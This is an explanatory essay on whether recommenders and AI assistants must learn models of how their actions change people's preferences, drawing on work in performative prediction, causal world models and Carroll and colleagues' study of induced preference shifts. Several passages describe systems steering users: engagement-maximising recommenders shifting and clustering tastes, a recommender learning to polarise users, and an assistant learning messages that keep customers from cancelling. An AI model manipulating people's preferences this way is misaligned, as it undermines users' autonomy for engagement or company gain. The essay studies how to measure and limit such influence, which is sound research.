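Using a fixed prediction rule would be an unreliable safeguard, because a model can sometimes still separate the effect of the predictions from the direct effect of the features. Suppose the rule is ŷ = x² and outcomes follow 2x + 3x². Anyone who knows that the direct effect of x is linear can infer that the 3x² term comes from the prediction. According to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, this works more generally when the deployed model is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome, which is common with modern models. A second method works when the system's output is a yes or a no. People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike but get different treatment, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off measures the effect of the treatment. Both methods assume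 that the direct effect and the prediction's effect add together. In experiments on census data with simulated effects, a model that took the old predictions as an extra input still worked under a new prediction rule when one of these conditions held. When none held, the extra input made its forecasts worse.

A system can learn how people respond to influence even from a task that sounds like merely tracking their preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained on records of what a recommender showed each user and what the user chose. The network estimates the user's next preferences from this history and is trained to predict the next choice. To forecast a new recommender's effect before it is deployed, the researchers simulate the user's choice from its list, add it to the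 history and repeat. In a simulated environment, the forecasts were almost as good as those made with the true rules of preference change. The method needs logs from varied recommenders, because otherwise the new one will produce histories unlike any in the training data.

The network is an influence model because the history in its input includes the recommender's past actions. An assistant that followed Alice's tastes by rereading its conversations with her would also be an influence model, because those conversations include its own suggestions.

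### Confounding in working recommenders

Records of actions can also suggest influence that doesn't exist. In a variant of World A, half the people are restless and shift with probability 0.4 whatever the system does, and the other half are settled and never shift. The overall rate is still 0.2. If the system gives action 1 to the restless people and action 0 to the settled ones, its records will show a shift rate of 0.4 after action 1 and 0 after action 0, exactly as in World B. Restlessness is a confounder, meaning it affects both which action a person receives and whether they shift.

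Economists have long had trouble telling whether a consumer's past choices cause their later ones or whether lasting differences in taste account for both. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, traces this problem to work by James Heckman in 1981.

*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) explains how ordinary engineering introduces confounding, even though companies that run recommenders have a record of everything that went into each recommendation. In its main example, a team recommends items at random, then trains a model to predict clicks from one feature of each user, x₁. This is sound, because the random choices didn't depend on any other feature. The team next adds a second feature, x₂, and the recommendations improve. Later the team decides that x₂ isn't worth the engineering cost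 and goes back to training on x₁ alone, with the latest day's records.

The recommender that produced those records was still using x₂, so x₂ is now a confounder. The new model credits some items with clicks that really came from the kind of user who was seeing them, and it picks the wrong items for some people. The correct calculation would average over the missing feature:

P(click | do(a), x₁) = Σ_x₂ P(click | a, x₁, x₂) P(x₂ | x₁).

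Here do(a) means that somebody sets the action rather than observing it. In the simulation, the click rate drops for one day and then recovers, because the next day's records come from a recommender that ignores x₂.

The error lasts longer in an A/B test, in which a company runs two versions on different users. If both versions train on pooled records, the version without x₂ keeps learning from recommendations that the other version chose using x₂. Keeping separate records solves the problem but leaves each version with less data. The same problem can arise when teams split the work, for example when one team predicts clicks and another predicts sales from a different set of features.

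Merkov and colleagues, who work at the advertising company Criteo, infer from how common these practices are that the problem is pervasive. Their evidence comes from simulations, and they don't measure the error in any working recommender. They also study clicks rather than preference change, but a model of preference change trained on the same records would have the same kind of error. A system with such a model would still have a model of influence, though an inaccurate one, so confounding doesn't guarantee that the system won't try to influence people.

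### Telling natural change from change the system caused

A designer might want to let people's preferences change as they would have anyway, while preventing the system from causing further change. This requires separating the observed drift into natural change and change caused by the system. If action 0 means doing nothing, the drift is entirely natural in World A and entirely caused by the system in World B. The drift model contains 0.2 in both cases, so it can't be used to separate them.

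The missing number is P(θ′ | θ, action 0), the response to inaction, which is one part of an influence model. In World B, the designer can calculate the rest of the model from it. If the natural rate is 0 and the observed rate is 0.2, action 1 must have a rate of 0.4. With more than two actions, the subtraction yields only the average effect of the others. A training process can impute a natural course so that the finished system never has to estimate one, but someone still has to obtain the number.

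Few companies can observe what their users would be like without the product. Carroll and colleagues (2022) approximate natural preference change by simulating a recommender that picks items at random. But a random feed also influences its readers, and its effect depends on which items are in the catalogue. The line between natural change and change caused by the recommender is therefore partly a convention, as is the choice to count showing ordinary news as a recommender doing nothing.

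Engineers who maintain predictive models face a version of this problem called concept drift, in which the process that produces their data changes over time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes external causes of drift, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients, from changes caused by the model's own use. For example, if a hospital predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted and arranges extra care, the patient may stay well, which changes the link between symptoms and readmission in the next batch of data.

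Standard drift detectors raise the same alarm whether a model's predictions caused the change or something else did. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) separates the two causes by experimenting with influence. For part of the time, its detector ignores the usual model and labels cases according to a fixed pattern, then swaps the labels after a set number of cases. It tests whether a kind of case becomes more common under one label but not the other. False alarms stayed at or below 20 percent in the paper's experiments. The detector worked well on two real datasets with simulated feedback added, but failed on a third, in which fewer than one case in 500 was positive. It also has to mislabel some cases on purpose, which could be unethical when the cases are people.

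The detector also has to start early. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that once a model has changed its population as far as it can, there is no drift left to detect. In World B, a system that always took action 1 would have shifted 99 percent of people after ten steps. Someone who started collecting data then would see almost nobody change and might conclude that preferences in World B are stable.

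### Asking people is also an action

The designer could ask people about their preferences instead of inferring them from behaviour, but asking can change preferences too. Kanwal and Tran note that even the order of the questions affects the answers. Some researchers model this by treating a preference as unsettled until someone asks about it. In these models, answering one question changes the state that the next question measures.

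In the notation used so far, a question q is another action, with its own response P(θ′ | θ, q). If the system asks every user the same question each week, the effect of asking becomes part of the drift. To isolate that effect, a designer could ask a random half of the users in January and all of them in February. Any difference between the halves in February is an effect of the January question. But the February question may also affect the February answers, and nobody can check this by comparison with users who weren't asked, because they gave no answers.

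A drift model built entirely from surveys still averages over how people respond to one kind of action, asking them questions. If the system chooses its own questions, it can influence people through them, and its logs of who was asked which question are data about how people respond.

### Performative prediction

The most developed mathematics of this problem comes from performative prediction, the study of predictions that affect what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because people react to published forecasts. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon found a partial answer. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the forecast ŷ, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, then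 R(ŷ) = ŷ for at least one forecast, and that forecast comes true after publication.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this to machine learning. They introduced the distribution map D(m), which gives the population's data once a model with parameters m is in use. (They write the parameters as θ, which already stands for a preference state here.) Risk(m, D) is the average loss, or error, of model m on data from D. A model can then be good in two senses:

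- A **stable** model m_S is the best model for the data that it produces itself, so it minimises Risk(m, D(m_S)).
- An **optimal** model m_O has the lowest risk once people have responded to it, so it minimises Risk(m, D(m)).

Their example is a biased coin, which can stand for a viewer's choice between comedy and drama. Half the viewers lean towards comedy (x = +1) and half towards drama (x = −1). The model predicts comedy with probability ½ + mx, and the viewer chooses it with probability ½ + μx + εmx. Here μ = 0.2 is the strength of the viewer's own leaning, and ε = 0.2 is how strongly the prediction influences the choice.

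Retraining means repeatedly fitting a new model to the data that the last one produced. In this example, each round replaces m with 0.2 + 0.2m. Starting from 0, m becomes 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. A model at that point correctly predicts that 75 percent of comedy fans will choose comedy.

The optimal model has m = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. It predicts that 83 percent of comedy fans will choose comedy, but only 77 percent do. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188), because overstating viewers' leanings strengthens them. Stronger leanings make viewers more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the overstatement increases it.

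Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point under these conditions:

- The population responds gradually. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart, where the distance between two sets of data is how far one would have to move the probability to turn one into the other.
- The loss is shaped like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere.
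- The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data.
- The response is weak enough that ε < γ/β.

The proof compares two starting models a distance d apart. Their populations differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βεd. The loss is bowl-shaped with curvature γ, so its lowest point moves by at most βεd/γ, which is less than d. Each round of retraining therefore brings the two models closer together, and they converge to the same point. In the comedy example, the gap to the stable point shrinks to a fifth of its size each round.

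If people respond abruptly to predictions, retraining can continue forever without settling. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when the forecast traffic level is ½ or more, and all take it when the forecast is lower. The true level is then 0 after a high forecast and 1 after a low one, so a retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0. Even less dramatic updates are likely to cause new drift, as *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) points out, and engineers then have to respond to that too. They also have only a sample of the data and a limited number of retraining rounds. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) constructs confidence regions for the stable point that account for how far retraining still is from reaching it. Its tests include a self-updating system that chooses which language model handles each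 request.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the risk of a new model m into two parts. If k is the model now in use, then

Risk(m, D(m)) = Risk(m, D(k)) + [Risk(m, D(m)) − Risk(m, D(k))].

The first part measures how well m fits people as they are now, and reducing it is learning. The part in brackets is the change that comes from people's response to m, and reducing it is steering. In the comedy example, moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the first part from 0.1875 to 0.1944, so it looks like a mistake on present data. Steering then subtracts 0.0111, bringing the total down to 0.1833. Nobody could know this in advance without some information about how viewers would respond to a model that isn't in use.

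Perdomo and colleagues describe the distribution map's output, D(m), as the data that would result from an intervention setting the model's parameters to m. The map is therefore an influence model for a whole population, where each action is deploying a model. It does not predict preferences directly, but the data it predicts include people's later choices, which can reflect how recommendations have changed what they like.

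Retraining needs only a sample from D(k), the population under the current model, and each round supplies a new one, so it never uses the map. A system can therefore follow people's preferences to a stable point without an influence model, even while it is changing those preferences. In the example, 70 percent of comedy fans would choose comedy if the predictions didn't favour either genre, and 75 percent do at the stable point. Engineers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it and seeing if anything changes, but this doesn't tell them what people would have been like under another model.

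This holds for a model that predicts people's behaviour under present conditions. But a recommender that predicts how long a user would stay on the site after each possible video is already predicting how the user would respond to its actions. Retraining such a model can lead it to steer users.

To steer, a system needs information about D for models other than the one in use. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) list randomised experiments, A/B tests and explicit models of the map as ways to get it. A system that experiments doesn't need a component that represents people. It can deploy a slightly different model, measure whether the risk falls, and keep going in that direction if it does. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender learned to polarise its users in a similar way, from a table of expected clicks. Steering therefore requires evidence about how people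 respond, but a record of what scored well may be enough.

The basic framework assumes that the same model always produces the same population, whatever came before, but Alice's taste for salt depends on months of earlier dinners. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that lets the population's state carry over from one deployment to the next. Retraining still converges in that setting under suitable conditions. The framework also assumes that only the model changes the population. Real preferences change for other reasons too, so the engineers have to solve the attribution problem before they can estimate the map.

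A company can gain more by steering its users if they respond strongly to its actions. Hardt and colleagues define performative power, P, as the largest average change in users' data that any of the company's available actions could cause. They prove that if a company only trains on past data, its expected loss is at most 4LP higher than if it steered as well as possible, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In their market model, personalisation increases a company's power and competition reduces it, sometimes to zero when two companies offer identical services. An assistant would therefore gain little from modelling how to influence users who could easily switch to an equally good rival. The theorem allows a much larger gain for a highly personalised assistant with no close rival.

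## When does good performance require a model of how people respond?

The polarising recommender had a single objective, and a table of expected clicks was enough to pursue it. A system that has to perform well in many situations, or at many tasks, has fewer ways to do so without modelling how people respond. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind show what performing well across situations or tasks requires. They concern environments in general, so applying them to people means treating the preference state θ as a variable in the environment and checking whether the theorems' assumptions still hold.

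### Adapting to a changed environment

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and receives a score. The paper describes the agent's environment as a causal Bayesian network. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The network can be used to predict what will happen if somebody sets a variable from outside.

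The agent faces many altered versions of this environment. Each version changes one or more variables by a rule that ignores the others, such as fixing a variable at one value. Some versions are mixtures, which apply one change with probability q and another otherwise. The agent receives a description of the change but cannot retrain. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible expected score.

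The theorem has three main conditions:

- The agent's regret is at most δ in every altered version, including all the mixtures.
- Its decision affects the score, but doesn't affect any other variable that the score depends on.
- No single policy is best in every version.

Richens and Everitt prove that anyone who knows the scoring rule can then reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions. The model covers every variable that affects the score, including those the agent can't observe. It is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be missing. The theorem also has rare exceptions where the numbers balance exactly, such as when a variable changes the spread of the score but not its average.

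The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a canteen has served its customers either low-salt or ordinary dinners for two months, and an assistant now picks a soup for each of them. It scores 1 if the soup matches the customer's taste and 0 if it doesn't. As in the earlier example, 80 percent of customers like mild soup after the low-salt dinners and 10 percent do after the ordinary ones. An observer can recover the 80 percent from the assistant's choices alone:

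1. The observer describes a customer who has had low-salt dinners, and the assistant picks mild soup.
2. The observer describes a customer whose taste somebody has fixed at salty, and the assistant picks salty soup.
3. The observer describes a mixture, in which the customer has had low-salt dinners with probability q and otherwise has the fixed salty taste. This customer likes mild soup with probability 0.8q, so mild soup is the better choice once 0.8q exceeds one half.
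4. The observer raises q from zero and sees the assistant switch to mild soup at q = 0.625. Dividing 0.5 by 0.625 gives 0.8.

Repeating the procedure for ordinary dinners gives 0.1, so the observer also learns that the menu affects taste. The full proof starts with the variables that affect the score directly and works backwards through their causes. The observer learns less from an imperfect assistant. With a regret of up to 0.1, the assistant could switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so the estimate could be anywhere between 0.73 and 0.89. Richens and Everitt also tested the method by using agents' decisions to learn the networks underlying 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables.

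The assistant in this example never chose the dinners, but it still needs to know how they affect taste, because it has to serve customers well whichever menu they have had. If its designers later let it plan the dinners too, it will already have the numbers it needs to model its influence through them. The theorem leaves out the assistant's own influence on people but covers influence by everyone else, such as advertisers, friends and rival recommenders. The argument applies only if the assistant's score depends on θ and it has to perform well when the causes of θ change. An assistant that always served customers of the same canteen, with the same menu, would not have to separate the effect of the menu from other influences on taste.

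Conversely, Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any other score that depends on the same variables. A model that an assistant learned to please customers could therefore help a company get something else from them.

### When the agent's own actions matter

Most assistants do affect the people they serve. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change the environment. One of its examples is a system that controls a garden sprinkler and whose score depends on how wet the grass is, which both the sprinkler and the rain affect.

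The theorem therefore seems to apply to the system's influence on preferences, but the version in Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), assumes that the observer already knows the direct effects of the agent's decision. If a recommendation changes a viewer's preferences directly, the observer must already know P(θ′ | θ, a). If the recommendation instead affects what the person watches, and watching affects θ, the observer needs to know only how the recommendation affects watching, and can recover the effect of watching on θ from the agent's policies. Whether the method recovers an influence model can therefore depend on how much detail the modeller puts in the diagram.

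The proof also needs an agent that behaves optimally after every change. In a shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan said they were still extending their work to imperfect agents. The 2024 theorem allows for mistakes and this extension allows for influence, but neither covers an ordinary assistant, which both makes mistakes and influences its users.

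### Pursuing many goals

The second theorem allows both mistakes and actions that change the environment's state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment the same and vary the agent's goals. The environment is an MDP without a reward function, with transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), and the agent observes the state in full. A simple goal is to reach one of certain states now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of simple ones, or choices between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

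The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability p = P(s′ | s, a), with an error of at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

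For a response with a true probability of 0.8, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Failure rate δ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The length of the goals an agent can achieve matters more here than its reliability. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must contain an accurate model if it achieves that rate on goals of depth 1,001. When the shortfall from the best possible success rate (δ) is small and the goal depth (n) is large, the model's error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

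Suppose Alice likes salty soup, and an agent can give her two months of low-salt dinners, after which she likes mild soup with probability 0.8. The agent must try this ten times, returning her to a preference for salty soup before each new attempt. It can aim for at most k successes or for more than k, and before starting it must text her if it chooses the low target or email her if it chooses the high one. The chance of more than seven successes is 68 percent, so at k = 7 the best agent emails her. The chance of at most eight is 62 percent, so at k = 8 it texts her. An observer who sees the agent switch to texting at k = 8 can estimate the probability that the dinners change her preference as 8/10. More attempts give a finer estimate, and a less competent agent may switch at a slightly different k.

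The bound is weak for rare responses. If an action changes one person in a hundred, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 could misestimate that probability by up to 0.015, so even an estimate of zero would be within the bound. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent does not need to learn some unlikely transitions. In a product with millions of users, such a transition could affect tens of thousands of people.

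Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the agents with the least training and 0.066 for those with the most. At depth 100, the errors were 0.156 and 0.032, and deeper goals hardly reduced them further. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guaranteed bound useless. The procedure still worked well for agents with a low average failure rate.

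These agents planned with an explicit model they had learned, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour without looking inside the agent. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one, so this conclusion depends on the proof.

### Applying the second theorem to people

If each state includes both the situation and the person's θ, as in the Dynamic Reward MDP, the transition probabilities are T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). An agent that met the theorem's conditions would have to contain an estimate of T, which includes an influence model. Here "contain" means only that the estimate can be worked out from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan.

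People fit some of the theorem's conditions badly. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the proof relies on returning to the same state repeatedly, but some changes in preferences may be permanent. Carroll and colleagues' theorem about long horizons assumes that the altered preferences never revert, so the two theorems can't both apply to the same model of a person. The conditions also require constant transition probabilities, although people respond differently as they age. Adding Alice's age to the state would solve that problem but make it impossible to return to an earlier state.

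The agent must also observe the whole state, but nobody observes θ directly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirement of full observation and allows the agent to choose at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin for its first move on every either-or goal, so its choices would reveal nothing.

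The extension to hidden states still requires goals that refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may need no model of the underlying world, for example when every state looks the same. He leaves open how much an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

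This matters for preferences because a company can check whether Alice says she likes the soup, but not whether she really does. Training on her answers rewards an assistant for predicting or influencing what she says. The theorem doesn't show that the assistant must also model how her underlying tastes change, though a model of her answers might be enough to manipulate her.

The proof for hidden states also relies on unlimited time. After its first move, an optimal agent can act at random until the right hidden state occurs. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delay carried a penalty, as it would for any assistant whose user is waiting.

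Cifuentes shows that an agent needs less generality than the original theorem suggests. In the soup example, an observer could offer the agent a choice between making Alice's taste shift r times in a row and having it fail to shift once. The best agent prefers the run of shifts when 0.8 to the power r is greater than 0.2, which is true for r = 7 and false for r = 8. From that switch, the observer can infer that the true probability of a shift is between about 0.80 and 0.81. To reveal an influence model, an assistant would need to be good at several goals that concern θ, but not at every imaginable goal.

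### What an agent can do without

Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on every one-step goal does not narrow the possible values of any individual transition probability. Such an agent only has to pick the best action for each goal, and if all actions had the same effects, every action would be equally good whatever the probabilities were.

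The result is less reassuring about influence than it sounds, because a ranking of messages by persuasiveness is useful for manipulation but falls short of what Richens and colleagues count as a world model. Suppose a one-step assistant aims to shift a person's preferences, and one message works on 40 percent of people while another works on none. To pick the first message, the assistant needs to know which works better, but not by how much.

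An agent with many goals can also do without some causal knowledge. Suppose two variables take their values at the same step and one affects the other. For example, Alice's low mood might make her want fast food, or the craving might lower her mood. To plan, an agent needs only P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each combination of mood and craving after an action, and the same probabilities usually fit either causal direction. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. If a doctor began treating Alice's mood, an assistant that had to predict her cravings would need to know which caused which.

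This gap does little to help designers keep out an influence model. P(s′ | s, a) already includes how Alice responds to the assistant's actions. The assistant can do without some of the explanation of why she responds that way, but not all of it.

Both theorems also assume that the agent receives an explicit description of its goal or of the change in its environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops this assumption. Its agent sees only its own history, so any information about which environment it is in has to come from memory. An assistant is often in this position with a new user, and has to work out from the conversation how the person responds. Part of any influence model it has may therefore be in its stored notes about the person, which an audit of the trained system alone would miss.

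### A travel assistant and a tutor

Suppose Alice asks a travel-booking assistant for a flight to Lisbon in June for under $400, and the assistant's score depends on whether the booking matches her request. The assistant may have many long goals, such as booking a trip with three connections or finding another route if an airline cancels, and it needs a good model of fares, seats and delays to achieve them. If Alice's preferences don't affect fares, seats or delays, a planner with a perfect model of those three things could do as well as possible on every travel goal without any information about how her preferences might change. Neither theorem requires this assistant to have an influence model.

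The task becomes harder if Alice might change her mind, because the assistant then has to forecast whether she will still want to go. Suppose a fixed ticket costs $300 and a fully refundable one costs $380. The refundable ticket is cheaper on average if the chance that she cancels is above 21 percent, because 380 × 0.79 is about 300. A drift model is enough if nothing the assistant does affects her decision. If the company judged the assistant on completed trips instead, the assistant would do better by learning which messages keep customers from cancelling, and it would need to predict how customers respond to them.

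The tutor's score depends on what a student cares about a year later, so its goal concerns θ from the start. Suppose teaching through projects gives this student a 50 percent chance of caring about mathematics in a year, and drills give a 30 percent chance. If the tutor chooses only once and has no other goal, it only needs to know that projects work better.

Now suppose the student's parents would be happy with either an interest in mathematics or a certificate in another subject, and want the tutor to pursue whichever is more likely. The certificate course has a known pass rate. The best tutor will choose projects when the pass rate is below 50 percent and the course when it is above. If the tutor chooses correctly for every possible pass rate, we can infer from its choices that the student has a 50 percent chance of responding to projects by becoming interested in mathematics. This argument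 works over a single year and doesn't require returning the student to an earlier state, so it avoids the least realistic conditions of the second theorem. However, it recovers only the responses that the tutor has to weigh against something else.

A tutor may have to cope when students move schools, make friends who hate mathematics or join a chess club. The 2024 theorem doesn't strictly cover the tutor, because teaching affects the student, but its reasoning suggests that a tutor who handles all these changes well must know how each one affects what students care about.

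A general assistant might receive both kinds of request. If its designers left out an influence model, it should still book travel well, but it would do worse on tasks whose success depends on changing what somebody wants. Users ask for some of these tasks themselves. Alice's request for help to eat better was closer to tutoring than to booking a flight, and an assistant that can't predict how her tastes respond to its menus will be worse at helping her.

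## What do learned models of people predict about influence in practice?

A tutor or assistant that needs a model of how to influence people has to learn it from data, and the learned model may be too inaccurate to help people or to manipulate them. Researchers have tested learned models on simulated users, whose preferences they can look up, and on real people, whose preferences they have to infer from answers and choices.

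### Forecasting a new recommender's effects

The fullest test on simulated users is a 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues, who trained a network on logs to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences.

Their model represents each item x and each preference state θ as a list of numbers. A user's enjoyment of an item is x·θ, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. At each step the recommender shows a list of items and the user picks one. The logs contain only the lists and the picks, so the researchers had to assume a rule that connects picks to preferences. Under this rule, the probability of picking x is proportional to

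(x's share of the list) × e^(β x·θ).

With a higher β, the user chooses more consistently. If half the items in a list are worth 1 to the user and the other half are worth 0, the user picks one of the better items 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and 98 percent when β is 4.

The network itself is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. It reads the lists and picks so far and outputs a probability for each preference state that the user might now be in. The choice rule converts those probabilities into a prediction about the next pick:

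P(pick | history, list) = Σ_θ P(pick | θ, list) P(θ | history).

Training improves this prediction without using true values of θ. The network can learn how preferences change only because the choice rule turns a wrong estimate of θ into wrong predictions about picks.

The researchers trained the network on 7,500 of 10,000 simulated histories and tested it on the rest. Each history had ten steps, and the histories came from a mixture of recommenders. To forecast what a new recommender would do, the researchers extended users' histories with simulated picks from its lists. Before each pick, they drew a preference state at random from the network's latest estimate. They averaged many of these simulated futures to get a forecast for the whole population of users.

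The users' true preferences changed by a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like. At each step, users moved towards preferences that the content they expected to see would satisfy, while still giving weight to what they already liked. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and all the users started near 130 degrees. Users chose more consistently where β was higher, and β peaked at 80 and 270 degrees. A recommender gets more engagement from predictable users, so it could increase engagement by moving users towards those two points.

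The network's estimates stayed close to the best possible ones even when the researchers gave it a partly wrong choice rule. A worse rule also produced worse predictions of the picks in the logs, so designers could notice the mistake without observing θ. The researchers then used the network to forecast how preferences would change under a recommender that chose at random. The network generated 1,000 histories, starting with no information about any user, and these closely resembled the histories of 1,000 of the "real" simulated users.

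It did worse on a recommender that had learned by reinforcement to maximise engagement. That recommender moved users' tastes far from where they started and clustered them in one region of the circle. A short-sighted recommender had a weaker effect of the same kind. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way.

Carroll and colleagues measured these changes by scoring every item the users picked in three ways: by the user's preferences at the time, by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have had under random recommendations, which they treat as natural. If a recommender has changed someone a great deal, the first score will be high and the other two low. For the engagement-maximising recommender, the results were:

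| Preferences used for scoring | True score | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | 7.49 | 5.58 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Total | 6.33 | 8.91 |

The network underestimated how much users would like their new content after the recommender changed their preferences, and overestimated how much they would have liked it with their natural preferences. The study defines the distance between two courses of preference change as the difference between the corresponding scores. By that measure, the recommender moved users 8.58 points away from their natural preferences, but the network's estimate was only 3.53, about 41 percent of the actual distance. This may be because a recommender that pushes hard in one direction produces histories unlike those in the logs. If so, such forecasts will tend to be least accurate for the recommenders that a safety check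 most needs to catch.

### The same model for influence and for restraint

A network that simulates users can also train recommenders, because its simulated picks can replace real ones. Carroll and colleagues trained two recommenders this way. The first maximised engagement, meaning the score under the user's preferences at the time. The second maximised the equally weighted sum of the scores under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. They call this second objective penalised because the recommender loses points for items that score badly under the initial or natural preferences. They also trained both kinds of recommender with direct access to the simulated users, to see how much the network's errors mattered.

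| Objective | Trained on | Score at the time | Initial | Natural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Engagement | Network | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Penalised | Users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Penalised | Network | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

All of these are true scores. The penalised recommender trained on the network did almost as well as the one trained on users, although the network misestimated how much a recommender could influence people. Its estimates were still accurate enough to rank the recommenders, since they also put both penalised ones well ahead of both unpenalised ones. For the recommender trained on users, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30 percent.

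The totals exaggerate the benefit, because the penalised recommender was trained on the same sum that the table uses to judge it. The low weight given to its users' own current preferences is also a real drawback, and someone glad to have discovered a new taste might object to it. The researchers accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete, and that a system that maximised only the score by initial preferences would try to stop people changing at all. The separate scores do show that an influence model can help a designer keep users near the preferences they would have had anyway.

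In the second row of the table, a recommender trained only on the network's simulations still learned to influence users so much that its choices scored −1.24 when judged by their initial preferences. The researchers built the network to detect and prevent influence, but it was also good enough to train a recommender to influence users. The two recommenders behaved differently only because their objectives differed, and a designer could also choose an objective that ignores any effect that works through preferences.

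Planning ahead made the recommender better for users when its objective included a penalty to account for changes in preference, and worse otherwise. With access to users, the penalised recommender reached a total of 16.05 when it planned and 12.90 when it was short-sighted. Without the penalty, the planner reached 6.33 and the short-sighted recommender reached 9.69.

These users were simulated, and the researchers chose a setting in which recommenders would gain by influencing them. The recommenders had only six kinds of list to choose from. Real people's tastes also respond to their beliefs about the world, which the simulated users did not have, and learning those effects might take far more data. The researchers could not have run the same test on real users, because they would have had no record of the users' true preferences to compare with the estimates.

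### Predicting answers and predicting effects

Researchers who study real people avoid this problem by running experiments. They show a message to a random half of a group, ask everyone the same question, and measure the difference between the two halves' average answers, which is called the treatment effect. Predicting one half's answers is a task for a value model, at least when the question is about what people favour, but predicting the treatment effect requires an influence model, though only for the average person.

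Companies don't build general language models specifically for either task, but the models' training data includes a great deal about both. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a 2026 *Nature* study, led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, that tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The researchers gave GPT-4 the messages and questions from each experiment, along with descriptions of imaginary participants that included their age, education and politics. They compared its simulated answers across conditions to get a predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, so GPT-4 could often predict which messages would work better. Combining its predictions with human forecasts gave better predictions than either alone.

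GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch* in the German newspaper taz, human forecasters make the same mistake, and GPT-4's accuracy fell considerably on a second set of 15 very large studies. Doubling every effect doesn't change which of two slogans ranks higher, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether a campaign was worth its cost or whether a chatbot's influence on its users was negligible.

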